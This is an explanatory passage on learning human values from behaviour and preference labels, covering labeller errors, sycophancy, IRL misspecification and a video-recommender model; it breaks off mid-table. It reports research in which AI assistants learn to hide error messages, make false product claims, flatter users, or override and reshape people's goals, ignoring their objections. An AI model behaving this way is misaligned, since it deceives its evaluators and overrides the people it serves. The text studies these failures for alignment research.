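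Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(α × r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = exp(α × r(A)) / (exp(α × r(A)) + exp(α × r(B)))

This is noisy rationality with two options, the same formula that gave 73% for the customer choosing between coffee and tea. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, state the assumption this way and cite an earlier proof that if labellers choose like this and see everything that happened, enough comparisons determine the total reward of every course of events up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. Lang and colleagues add that the assumption is false in practice, and expect real labellers to cause problems at least as bad as those they analyse.

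A developer who trains on comparisons assumes a planner for the labeller that makes only random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to the labeller too, because her labels are part of her policy. Merker and colleagues point out that the formula also has no explicit model of attention, so it treats a labeller who overlooked something the same as one who didn't mind it.

### Independent and shared errors

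Noisy rationality is a reasonable model of a labeller whose errors are independent of everyone else's. Suppose eleven people label each case, and each is wrong 10% of the time for reasons of their own. The majority is wrong only if at least six of them are:

P(majority wrong) = Σ (ways to choose k people from 11) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(11 − k), summed over k from 6 to 11 ≈ 0.0003

That is about 0.03% of cases. Now suppose all eleven share a misconception that makes them wrong on the same 10% of cases.

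| | Independent errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller is wrong | 10% of cases | 10% of cases |
| The majority of 11 is wrong | 0.03% | 10% |
| The majority of 101 is wrong | Practically never | 10% |
| All 11 agree | 31% | 100% |

A developer who used agreement between labellers as a measure of quality would prefer the group with the shared error. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same weakness. If 90% of labellers pick the right answer and 10% slip, the right answer gets a reward about 2.2 higher (the natural logarithm of 9, with α = 1). If they all pick the wrong answer, the formula fits best when the wrong answer's reward is infinitely higher. Developers limit the size of this gap, but a shared error still looks like a very strong preference.

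Most groups of labellers will make both independent and shared errors. If only 1% of cases involve a shared error, the majority is wrong more than thirty times as often as with independent errors alone, and hiring more people won't help. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove a bias that lies in the structure of the comparisons. The arithmetic supports this for more labels of the same kind, but not for labels from people who have checked the facts.

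Shared errors are also easier for a program to learn, because they follow a pattern. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the camera footage and label whether the diamond is still there, and a second program learns from these labels to answer the same question using what the AI has worked out. It might learn to report what the AI has worked out about the diamond, or to predict what a person would conclude from the footage. Both fit the training data equally well unless the labellers make a mistake. Predicting the person then fits better, because it reproduces the mistake. A program that learned to do this would report that the diamond was safe whenever a thief's camera trick would fool a human viewer.

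Testing the program on labels held back from training won't reveal the problem, because the test measures agreement with the labellers. A program that has learned their shared errors will score higher than one that is right.

### What labellers believe about the system

Labellers often judge behaviour partly by what they expect to happen next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, use the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. Suppose that arriving by the short road is worth 10, arriving by the long road is worth 8 and going over the cliff is worth −90 (invented numbers). If the car goes over the cliff with probability c, the short road is worth

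10 × (1 − c) − 90 × c = 10 − 100c

The cliff road is the better choice only if c is below 2%. A labeller who thinks that c is 1% will prefer a video of the car on the cliff road. If c is really 5%, the car will learn to take a road worth 5 to her instead of one worth 8, although she knows exactly what she wants.

Dandekar and colleagues put this into the comparison formula by replacing each action's reward with its "advantage". The advantage is how much better the action is than the system's usual behaviour in that state, assuming the system then behaves as the labeller expects. They prove that, in a simple setting without noise, if the labeller misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ / (1 − β), where β is the discount factor.

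They also ran simulations on a grid of 49 squares with a goal and two cliffs. The system moved at random a fixed share of the time, and a simulated labeller had her own belief about how large that share was. The table shows the average total reward after training for the most and least reliable systems.

| Share of random moves the labeller expected | System that never moved at random | System that did so half the time |
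|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −7.36 |

In both columns the system did best when the labeller was right about how reliable it was. The largest loss came when the labeller underrated a reliable system, which then learned to take needless precautions. But true beliefs weren't always best. A system that moved at random 10% of the time earned more with a labeller who thought it never did (3.11) than with one who knew the truth (1.47).

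Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's labels depend on such beliefs. They showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well, others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a control group neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos, each showing a faster and a more cautious way of driving the same route. Participants who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If you picked one person from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would be the more cautious about 31 percentage points more often than the one who had seen good driving.

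The evidence is only suggestive. After attention checks and balancing, 138 of 259 participants remained, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. In written comments, participants who had seen the crash described the car as less capable, which suggests that it affected their beliefs. But it may also have changed how much they cared about safety, so the problem of separating beliefs from values applies to the labellers too.

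### Labellers who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues study evaluators whose beliefs are wrong because they can't see everything the system did. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The assistant can hide error messages. If a program doesn't appear in the log, the assistant either didn't try to install it or tried, failed and hid the error message.

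Suppose that a successful installation is worth 6, not trying 0, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −5 because the user won't know what to fix. Suppose also that half of all attempts succeed. The evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log means a hidden failure, so she values a silent log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

| What the assistant does | True average value | How it looks to the evaluator |
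|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Tries and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1 |

Training on her comparisons teaches the assistant to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call it "deceptive inflation" when a system scores better by making its evaluator overestimate its performance more. With these numbers, the incentive disappears only if she thinks that at least 80% of silent logs come from hidden failures.

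An evaluator's suspicion can also distort what the assistant learns. In another example, a program installs silently when all goes well, but the assistant can turn on a detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. If she suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the installation, it learns to produce the log every time. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", which means giving up real value to avoid being underestimated. They prove a result for cases where the log depends only on what happened. Compared with a system that is best but doesn't look best, one that looks best but isn't must show overjustification, the behaviour in the previous example, or both.

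A developer who knew what the evaluator believed could build those beliefs into the formula. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the two examples. Standard training failed in all four. Training that allowed for her beliefs found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. Even when training allows for her beliefs, her choices reveal only an average of the values she gives to a successful installation with error messages on and one with them switched off, because both leave the same log. A reward function that gives an enormous reward for succeeding with the messages switched off can therefore fit her choices perfectly.

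Without such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. But nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complicated computer system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what evaluators expect about the features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a formal model of this kind.

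Evaluators also can't see the future. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots like the one that recommended the television. The chatbot had information about the features of three products that the customer lacked. The customer's true utility was 0 if she bought nothing, −1 if the product she bought lacked what she needed, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. A larger language model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations, providing 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

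When the judge chose straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. Liang and colleagues then showed the judge a simulated outcome of the purchase before the choice, and true utility rose along with satisfaction. The simulation doesn't have to be accurate to help. The chatbot's claims about the screen don't affect which screen arrives in the simulation, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying. Liang and colleagues report that the method also improved both measures in an online study with people.

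### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with what a user believes, even when the user is wrong. It is probably the best-documented case of a labelling error that training makes worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how this happens. In their idealised model, training changes the probability of each answer according to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(t × reward)

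where t measures how hard the developer optimises. If agreeing answers tend to get higher rewards than correcting ones, training makes agreement more common.

The gap in rewards comes from the labels. Take all pairs in which one answer agrees with a user's false belief and the other corrects it. If labellers prefer the agreeing answer in 62% of choices for every such pair, the Bradley-Terry formula with α = 1 gives it a reward higher by

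ln(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.5

Suppose the model agreed with the false belief half the time before training, and all answers of the same kind get the same reward. With t = 1, the trained model will agree 62% of the time, which is how often the labellers preferred the agreeing answer. With t = 4, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of exp(4 × 0.5) ≈ 7.4, and the model will agree 88% of the time, so training has greatly amplified the labellers' mild bias. The effect is smaller if the model was already sure of the facts. With t = 4, a model that agreed only 1% of the time before training would agree about 7% of the time afterwards.

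The gap may not appear even when most labels favour agreement, because the formula averages the log-odds. Suppose labellers prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is obviously right. The average is then slightly negative, so mild training would reduce sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had the model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more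 sycophantic on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and more truthful on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although the reward models scored the correcting answers higher on most of the questions. However, the model wrote the 128 answers to each question under instructions to agree or to correct, so they may differ from the answers it would normally give.

Users seem to reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. It also reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own. Participants rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to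 use it again. A developer who trained on such ratings would get a more sycophantic model.

It is less clear what kind of error these labellers are making, because they could choose the same answer for different reasons. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a labeller may prefer the answer that feels more supportive, or may share the user's misconception. She may also not have checked whether the answer was true. If she values kindness, her label is correct by her own standards and the developer has asked the wrong question. If she shares the misconception, she needs the facts, and if she didn't check, she needs more time.

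### Answers that persuade without being correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that training on human feedback can make a model's errors harder for people to catch. In the study, 35 people judged a model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. After the models were trained on human feedback or an imitation of it, people approved of their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but it was hardly more often correct. The share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted on one version of the question task rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the students' own tests.

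These numbers are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that a large part of the findings may be due to major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. In their article they don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. But the study by Wen and colleagues is no longer good evidence of how strongly ordinary training pushes models to do so. The results on sycophancy and on the shopping chatbots don't depend on that study.

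### Labels that models produce from written principles

Developers can replace human labellers with a language model that compares answers according to written principles. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because explicit rules could avoid the biases of human labellers. A rule such as "do not endorse a false claim" applies to every label, and anyone can read it and object to it, whereas human labellers' preference for agreement is not written down.

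Someone still has to write the principles, and the labels will contain that person's mistakes and omissions. For example, Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for their programming experiment, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the task. They chose this rule to imitate how people check programs, and it mislabelled every faulty program that passed both tests.

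The labels also contain the errors of the model that applies the principles. To follow the rule about false claims, it has to distinguish false claims from true ones. It learned largely from human writing, and often from human feedback as well, so it may repeat the misconceptions of the people it replaces. It may also have no more information than they do. In Liang and colleagues' main experiments, the judge whose satisfaction ratings rose as the chatbot's advice got worse was a language model. False claims about televisions misled it because it rated the conversation before it had information about what the customer would receive.

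When the same model is asked eleven times, its errors are much closer to shared than to independent, because every copy has the same misconceptions. Using different models might help, but only to the extent that their errors differ, and models trained on similar data may make similar errors.

### How far better judging can go

Judging is often easier than doing, which is an argument for labels, but this depends on the conditions. In Wen and colleagues' study, people had three minutes to choose between two answers about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Even before the disputed training, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, not much better than chance. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. So people could do the task, and the labels were poor because the labellers were rushed.

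Developers can also give labellers better information. Merker and colleagues' robot learned rewards by asking people to compare two movements. Telling people which aim to concentrate on significantly improved the learned rewards, beyond the gain from choosing better questions. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about a system's known limits, or collecting labels during training and regularly showing people how the system currently behaves. Liang and colleagues' method gives labellers the outcome. These remedies correct false beliefs or lapses of attention, but they would not change the label of someone who prefers to hear that she is right.

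A developer can audit labels for that preference by showing labellers the same two answers twice, once in reply to a user who believes a claim and once in reply to a user who doubts it. If their preference changes with the user's opinion, they are rewarding agreement. Shapira and colleagues also expect more sycophancy when the person who asked the question labels the answers, because that person is more likely than an independent labeller to hold the misconception in the question. They haven't tested this, but a developer could by giving the same answers to independent labellers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a framework for auditing labels for another shared error, which arises when the labellers' state changes. The audit looks for the correlations this error leaves in the data.

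Once an audit has found a bias, the developer can correct for it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement, on questions that contain a false belief

In the example with the 62% preference, λ is 0.5, equal to the gap the labels created. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to tell which beliefs are false, and the researchers haven't tested it in training. The approach is also familiar, since the developer has named a bias and built it into the planner, in this case the labeller's.

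### From the actor to the judge

Learning from labelled examples therefore still requires separating beliefs, planning and values, but in the person who judges rather than the person who acts. Even Supervised Reward Inference works only if whoever supplied the known rewards judged them correctly. Using labels is worthwhile when people judge more reliably than they act, which is not always the case.

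| Case | Which is probably the better guide? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bob and his cigarettes | His judgement, at a time when he has no craving | Addiction affects what he does more than what he says he wants |
| A television that hasn't arrived | Neither | Her purchase and her rating both rest on what the chatbot told her |
| The same television after a month | Her judgement | She has seen the screen |
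| An experienced driver choosing a gap in traffic | Her conduct | She acts on skills she can't describe, and a video leaves out much of what she uses |

A developer can check this in tasks where the goal is known, by measuring how often people choose the right action and how often they recognise it when they see it. If they recognise it more often than they choose it, labels are the better source for that task, and probably for similar ones. Where no goal is known, the developer can at least compare what people do with what they say about it. When someone's labels and actions disagree, one of them must be misleading, and it is worth asking her about the difference. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same error can affect both.

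## Which mistakes in the split do most harm

No split will be exactly right, so anyone who relies on one needs to know how much harm its errors can do. A small error that nobody notices may do more harm than a large one that the person can limit by stopping the system.

### How far a wrong planner distorts the inferred values

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) tests whether a nearly correct planner leads to nearly correct values. It measures the planner's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour. To calculate this, divide the real probability of each action by the probability the planner gives it, take the logarithm, and average over the person's real actions. The result is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match. The error in the values is the squared distance between the inferred parameters of the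 reward function and the true ones.

The paper's first result is a discouraging proof about environments with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel by any angle. For any record of behaviour, there could be a person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed planner, but for whom the squared error in the inferred values is more than half the largest possible. Suppose the record contains turns of 10.37 and 22.81 degrees. The proof constructs a driver who is unusually likely to turn by exactly those angles and otherwise behaves as the planner predicts. The two angles are a negligible share of all possible angles, so the driver differs very little from the planner overall, but they are the only angles the observer sees.

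Hong and colleagues think that such a driver is unlikely to exist. They prove a more reassuring result for planners that satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

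average squared error in the values ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the planner's error therefore halves the limit on the error in the values. The condition doesn't always hold, and the paper includes a simple navigation task that violates it.

The limit can also be too loose to use. If the person has false beliefs about what her actions cause, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

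2 × |A| × R_max × Δ / (1 − β)²

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, β the discount factor and Δ the largest error in her beliefs about any action. With five actions, a largest reward of 1, β = 0.9 and Δ = 0.01, the bound comes to 10. A planner with a divergence of 10 gives her typical action a probability about 22,000 times too low, so a bound of 10 is of little use.

Their experiments were more encouraging than the formula. On three small grids, simulated people could walk to a goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer point worth 1. Some underestimated the 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction, and others discounted the future too heavily. The error in the inferred value always grew gradually with the error in the assumed planner. The researchers also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, many of whom misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough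 sideways. They trained a program to imitate these players, and tested assumed planners that mixed the imitation with near-optimal play in different proportions. Planners that contained more of the imitation gave more accurate estimates of which landing pad the players were aiming for.

This evidence is modest because the observer had only one number to find in each task. Mixing in the imitation also brings the planner closer to the players in every respect at once, whereas a psychologist improving a model of people might correct one bias and leave another untouched.

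Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring the difference between reward functions by squared distance, because doubling every reward gives a large distance but changes no decision. If coffee is worth 0.01 and tea 0, swapping the two values reverses the preference, yet the distance is tiny. Their own measure ignores differences that never affect which policy is better, and puts all reward functions on the same scale. It runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

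By this measure, small errors about behaviour can lead to large errors about values. For example, a customer with α = 1 who values coffee 0.01 more than tea will order coffee 50.25% of the time. An observer who underestimates this figure by half a percentage point will infer that she prefers tea. Skalse and Abate prove that such reversals are possible under any planner for which small changes in the reward function produce only small changes in behaviour, as they do under noisy rationality.

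If the customer barely cares which drink she gets, the wrong one is worth only 0.01 less to her. Skalse and Abate's measure leaves out the size of the stakes, so it makes this case look worse than it is. But a customer who values coffee 10 more than tea and gives almost no attention to her order, with α = 0.001, would also order coffee 50.25% of the time. The same small error could get her a drink worth 10 less to her.

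They also prove that an observer with a slightly wrong discount factor can't guarantee an error below 0.5. The reason is that behaviour determines the reward function only up to a potential, and the discount factor enters into the potential. Suppose an observer assumes β = 0.90, but the person's discount factor is 0.91. The observer can't exclude a reward function that pays her an extra 900 for entering the kitchen and charges her 1,000 for leaving it one step later:

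with the assumed discount factor: 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0

with the real one: 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10

A system that inferred this reward function and planned with the real discount factor would try very hard to keep her out of the kitchen. Small errors about how the environment works cause the same problem, but a wrong value of α doesn't if α is the same for all her choices.

These theorems limit what an observer can guarantee, but they don't measure how often the inference goes wrong. The kitchen example needs rewards of around 1,000, so an observer who could rule out rewards of that size would avoid it. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might help, as long as the true one isn't excluded. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume a limit of this kind. Their program chooses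 the environments in which to watch a person, and is designed to learn rewards that will still be useful elsewhere. If she doesn't act as they assume, their guarantee weakens in proportion to how far she falls short of optimal behaviour. Mistakes that lose her little reward therefore do little damage to the inference. The guarantee is much weaker for someone like Bob, the long-term smoker, whose mistakes lose him a great deal of reward.

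Mistakes about which options people had can be just as serious. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues which found that such mistakes are sometimes catastrophic. For example, someone may eat in the staff canteen every day because nothing else is open. An observer who thinks she could have gone to any of 20 restaurants will conclude that she loves canteen food.

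Hong and colleagues give developers good reason to keep improving a planner. Someone who needs a guarantee should give more weight to Skalse and Abate, who recommend that developers use IRL cautiously and examine the learned reward functions carefully.

### Treating a biased person as rational

The errors so far were mostly small. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied the larger error of assuming noisy rationality when the person has a systematic bias. They simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including optimism, loss aversion and several kinds of short-sightedness. In each of 20 random environments, the observer chose among 64 possible reward functions.

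An observer that assumed noisy rationality did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior, because it became confident of the wrong reward function and the scoring rule penalises that heavily. In a grid example, a person who looks only four steps ahead walks to the nearer of two rewards because she hasn't noticed the other one. An observer that assumes she compared them will infer that the distant reward can't be worth much more.

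A roughly correct model avoided most of this damage. An observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. The same was true of an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a limited planning distance and heavy discounting.

A bias can even make values easier to infer. In Chan and colleagues' driving simulation, a driver who plans well ahead merges between two cars however much she cares about speed, but one who looks only a short way ahead will leave the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed. After watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, an observer considering four possible reward functions gave the true one a probability of about 25%, no better than chance. After watching a driver who planned three steps ahead, the observer gave it about 50%. So the damage comes from leaving a bias out of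 the model, and the bias itself may be useful evidence. However, all of these people were simulated, and an observer of real people wouldn't be told which bias to look for.

### Overestimating how carefully people choose

An observer who assumes noisy rationality also has to choose α. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that setting α too high does far more harm than setting it too low.

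Suppose a customer prefers coffee to tea, but an observer thinks it equally likely that coffee is worth 1 more or 1 less to her than tea. The table shows what the observer concludes if the customer absent-mindedly orders tea once, and if she instead orders coffee ten times in a row.

| α that the observer assumes | Probability that she prefers tea, after one slip | Probability that she prefers coffee, after ten coffees |
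|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |

An observer that assumes a high α reaches the right conclusion sooner than one that assumes a low α, but a single slip is enough to make it almost certain of the wrong conclusion. The same slip hardly misleads an observer that assumes a low α. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed α rises. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function fits her choices at least as well as any other, whatever α the observer assumes.

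The researchers simulated people navigating small grids, gave the observer only five pieces of feedback, and measured the regret from acting on the inferred rewards. A default of α = 1 did badly when people were much less reliable than this assumes. Estimating α from people's behaviour in tasks with known goals did nearly as well as knowing it. The researchers report that estimating α also helped when people had systematic biases, both in simulations and in a study with real users. When no good estimate is available, they advise guessing low.

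This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong α does no harm, because their observer has the person's complete policy and can see that the customer usually orders coffee. When an observer has only a few orders, the assumed α determines how much a single slip counts.

The finding also bears on Chan and colleagues' results, because their observer assumed α = 10. Part of its failure may have come from overconfidence rather than from leaving out the bias. Even with a low α, though, an observer that leaves out the bias still reaches the wrong conclusion, but more slowly.

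### What a system does with each mistake

An error in the inferred values that is harmless in a research paper can do serious harm in an assistant, because its effect depends on what the system does next, whether the person notices and whether anyone can repair the damage.

Suppose every visit to the doughnut shop leaves the man one unit worse off. Left alone, he goes on 80% of evenings, so he loses 0.8 an evening on average. An assistant that mistakes his bias for a value has doughnuts delivered every evening, which raises his average loss to 1. He is unlikely to complain, because he is getting what he usually chooses. He also eats the doughnuts, which the assistant takes as further evidence that he values them. He can cancel the deliveries at any time, but if he does so after ten years, the harm from those years will remain.

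The opposite mistake is easier to see. Out of love, a woman sends money every month to a brother who never repays her. Her budgeting assistant classifies this as a failure to plan and blocks the transfer. She will notice as soon as the payment fails, but her brother may lose his flat before she can send the money. The main danger is that if the assistant already classifies her as irrational about her brother, it may treat her angry complaint as more evidence of irrationality.

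When a system mistakes a false belief for a value, the person has no reason to object. If the woman who takes an ineffective drug believes that it works, an assistant that infers she wants it for its own sake will reorder it each month and find a cheaper supplier, and she will think it is doing an excellent job. A short conversation with a doctor could correct her belief, whereas the man who is tempted by doughnuts may already know everything a doctor could tell him. But an assistant that tries to maximise the number of pills she takes would do better at that goal if she never had the conversation.

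A reversed reward function leads a system to seek out what the person most dislikes. The woman who eats a snack when tired and a salad when rested would lose her one salad and complain. Her complaint would be enough to correct the system if it expected her complaints to be sincere. However, the reversed reward function fits her behaviour only if she tends to do the opposite of what is good for her. A system that accepted both the reversed reward function and this assumption about her would interpret "stop" as a sign to continue. Somebody else would have to switch it off or change its code.

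Complete reversals are improbable, because they imply that people are wrong about nearly everything. It is common, though, to reverse a single preference. In the doughnut example, the assistant has one of the man's preferences backwards but may be right about the others.

| Mistake | What the system does | Would the person notice? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bias taken for a value | Feeds the bias | Often not, because it resembles what she would have chosen | Each act usually can, but a strengthened habit is hard to undo |
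| A value taken for a bias | "Corrects" her | Usually at once | Yes, if the system accepts her objection in time |
| A false belief taken for a value | Helps her act on the belief | Not until she learns the truth | The system's behaviour can, but some consequences can't |
| A reversed reward function | Brings about what she dislikes | At once | Yes, unless the system reverses her objections too |

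### Why a system might take control

A system that blocks the woman's transfer to her brother does so because it has her values wrong. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even a system with the right values has a reason to overrule people. In their model, the system chooses once, at the start, whether to leave the person alone or change her so that from then on she perfectly pursues a goal the system chooses. This is an extreme form of overruling, and their examples include manipulative propaganda, drugs and coercive brain surgery.

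Suppose the system has correctly learned a person's reward function R and that she makes mistakes in pursuing it. It can turn her into someone who pursues R perfectly, and the gain equals her regret, so the system gains more by overriding a more irrational person. The woman with the two meals gets 1 by herself and could get 2, so the system gains 1 by choosing her dinner for her.

A second argument applies even to someone who never makes mistakes. Suppose the system gives a small probability ε to the idea that whatever she wants after the change is what she truly values. It can then choose a new goal that is very easy to satisfy. Overriding her is worth

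ε × (value of her new life by the new goal) + (1 − ε) × (value of her new life by her present values)

Suppose her present life is worth 10 to her. The system could give her a goal so easy to achieve that her new life would be worth 100 by that goal and 9.5 by her present values. With ε = 1%, overriding her present values is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 ≈ 10.4, which is more than 10. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else.

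Their model leaves out ordinary ways of helping. For example, the system can't put a ready-made salad in the fridge, although this would also bring the woman's total to 2 without changing her mind. The argument therefore shows only that overriding her is better than doing nothing. The model also gives no value to making one's own decisions, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Suppose that choosing her own dinner is worth s to her each evening. Leaving her alone is then worth 1 + 2s, compared with 2 for overriding her, so the system should leave her alone if s is above 0.5. The system therefore has to get s right as well, and it can't learn s from records of what she eats.

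Armstrong and Mindermann describe their argument as the darker side of one by Smitha Milli and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that a robot that served people's preferences best would not blindly obey an irrational person. In the example of the two meals, obeying the woman gives her 1, while ignoring her gives her 2 if the system has her values right and 0 if it has them reversed. If q is the probability that it has them right, ignoring her gives her 2q on average, which is better than obeying her whenever q is above one half.

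That is a low threshold, and q is the system's own estimate. Ghosal and colleagues' results give one reason the estimate might be too high, since an observer who overestimates how carefully people choose becomes too sure of what they want. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Milli and colleagues also show that a system with the wrong model of a person's reward function can make disastrous decisions with great confidence.

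If a system disobeys the woman's order, she can still protest, and her protest is evidence that it was wrong. If the system overrides her by changing what she wants, her later behaviour will fit the system's goal and can't expose the mistake, so an error that would have been temporary becomes permanent.

### Is it more dangerous to know people's weaknesses than their values?

A system may also exploit people's mistakes because its own goal differs from theirs. Gorman and Armstrong built a simple model of a video recommender to compare the danger of knowing people's irrationalities with the danger of knowing their preferences. Every day, the recommender picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user. Its goal is to get her to watch the video to the end, whether or not this is good for her.

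Each video has five features that relate to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that relate to irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Every feature is a number between 0 and 1, and each user has ten corresponding numbers. Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user on the five preference features, and Δ_p is the distance on the other five. Then

probability that she watches to the end = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

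value to her of watching = 10 − 100 × Δ_R²

Whatever else she might have done with the time is worth 0, so a video is good for her only if Δ_R² is below 0.1. Two invented videos illustrate the conflict:

| | A film she would enjoy | A mediocre film full of tricks |
|---|---|---|
| Δ_R² | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Δ_p² | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Chance that she watches to the end | 47% | 77% |
| Value to her if she does | 5 | −3 |

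A recommender that wants views will pick the mediocre film.

Gorman and Armstrong averaged their results over 150 simulated users. A recommender with full information about the users got them to finish about 77% of the videos, but the average value to users was about −2.4. A recommender that always chose the video the user would like best had a completion rate of only about 46%, but the average value to users was about +3. A third started with no information about the users, and its completion rate began below 40% and rose as it learned. Of the last two, one started with the users' preferences and the other with their irrationalities. Both were equally good at getting views, but users did better with the one that started with their preferences.

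Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI to know human irrationalities than human values, however powerful the AI is. Their model gives little independent support for this, because the result follows from how its formulas are set up. Both sets of features enter the viewing formula in the same way, so knowing either set was equally useful to the recommender. But the value formula counts only the preference features, so a recommender that starts by matching preferences must provide more value to its users than one that starts by matching irrationalities.

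The claim that users ended up worse off than if they had done something else also depends on a chosen number, the 10 in the value formula. If it were 20, the mediocre film would be worth 7 to the user instead of −3.

In the simulation, the recommender given only users' preferences gradually learned their irrationalities from what they watched, and its value to them fell. The one given only their irrationalities learned their preferences, and its value to them rose. Both values moved towards the −2.4 of the recommender given full information. Withholding information about people's weaknesses from a system that learns from their behaviour only delays the harm. Changing the goal made a lasting difference, because the recommender that chose what users would like best kept its value to them positive.

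Gorman and Armstrong point out that their model treats having one's irrationality exploited as neutral, though in real life it may be unpleasant. Users may also suffer if they suspect that a website is manipulating them. They cite a field experiment in which some clicks came from people having trouble finding what they wanted, so a system that maximised clicks would have made this frustration more common. Including such harms in the model would strengthen their conclusion.

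The argument is also weaker because its model leaves out threats. It assumes that an AI that knows only someone's preferences has to offer a decent trade to get what it wants, but the AI could instead threaten something the person loves. The model also leaves out good uses of knowledge about weaknesses, such as planning a route home that avoids the doughnut shop. The conclusion is plausible for a system whose goals differ from its users' goals and that can only tempt them. But when an assistant is trying to help, not knowing people's weaknesses causes it to feed them.

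### An ordering of the mistakes

A rough way to compare the mistakes is

harm = loss per day × days until someone stops it + damage that nobody can undo

The table leaves out the last term and uses invented numbers. It compares a system that people can correct with one that runs for 3,000 days whatever they say.

| Mistake | Loss per day | Days until someone stops it | Harm if people can correct the system | Harm if they can't |
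|---|---|---|---|---|
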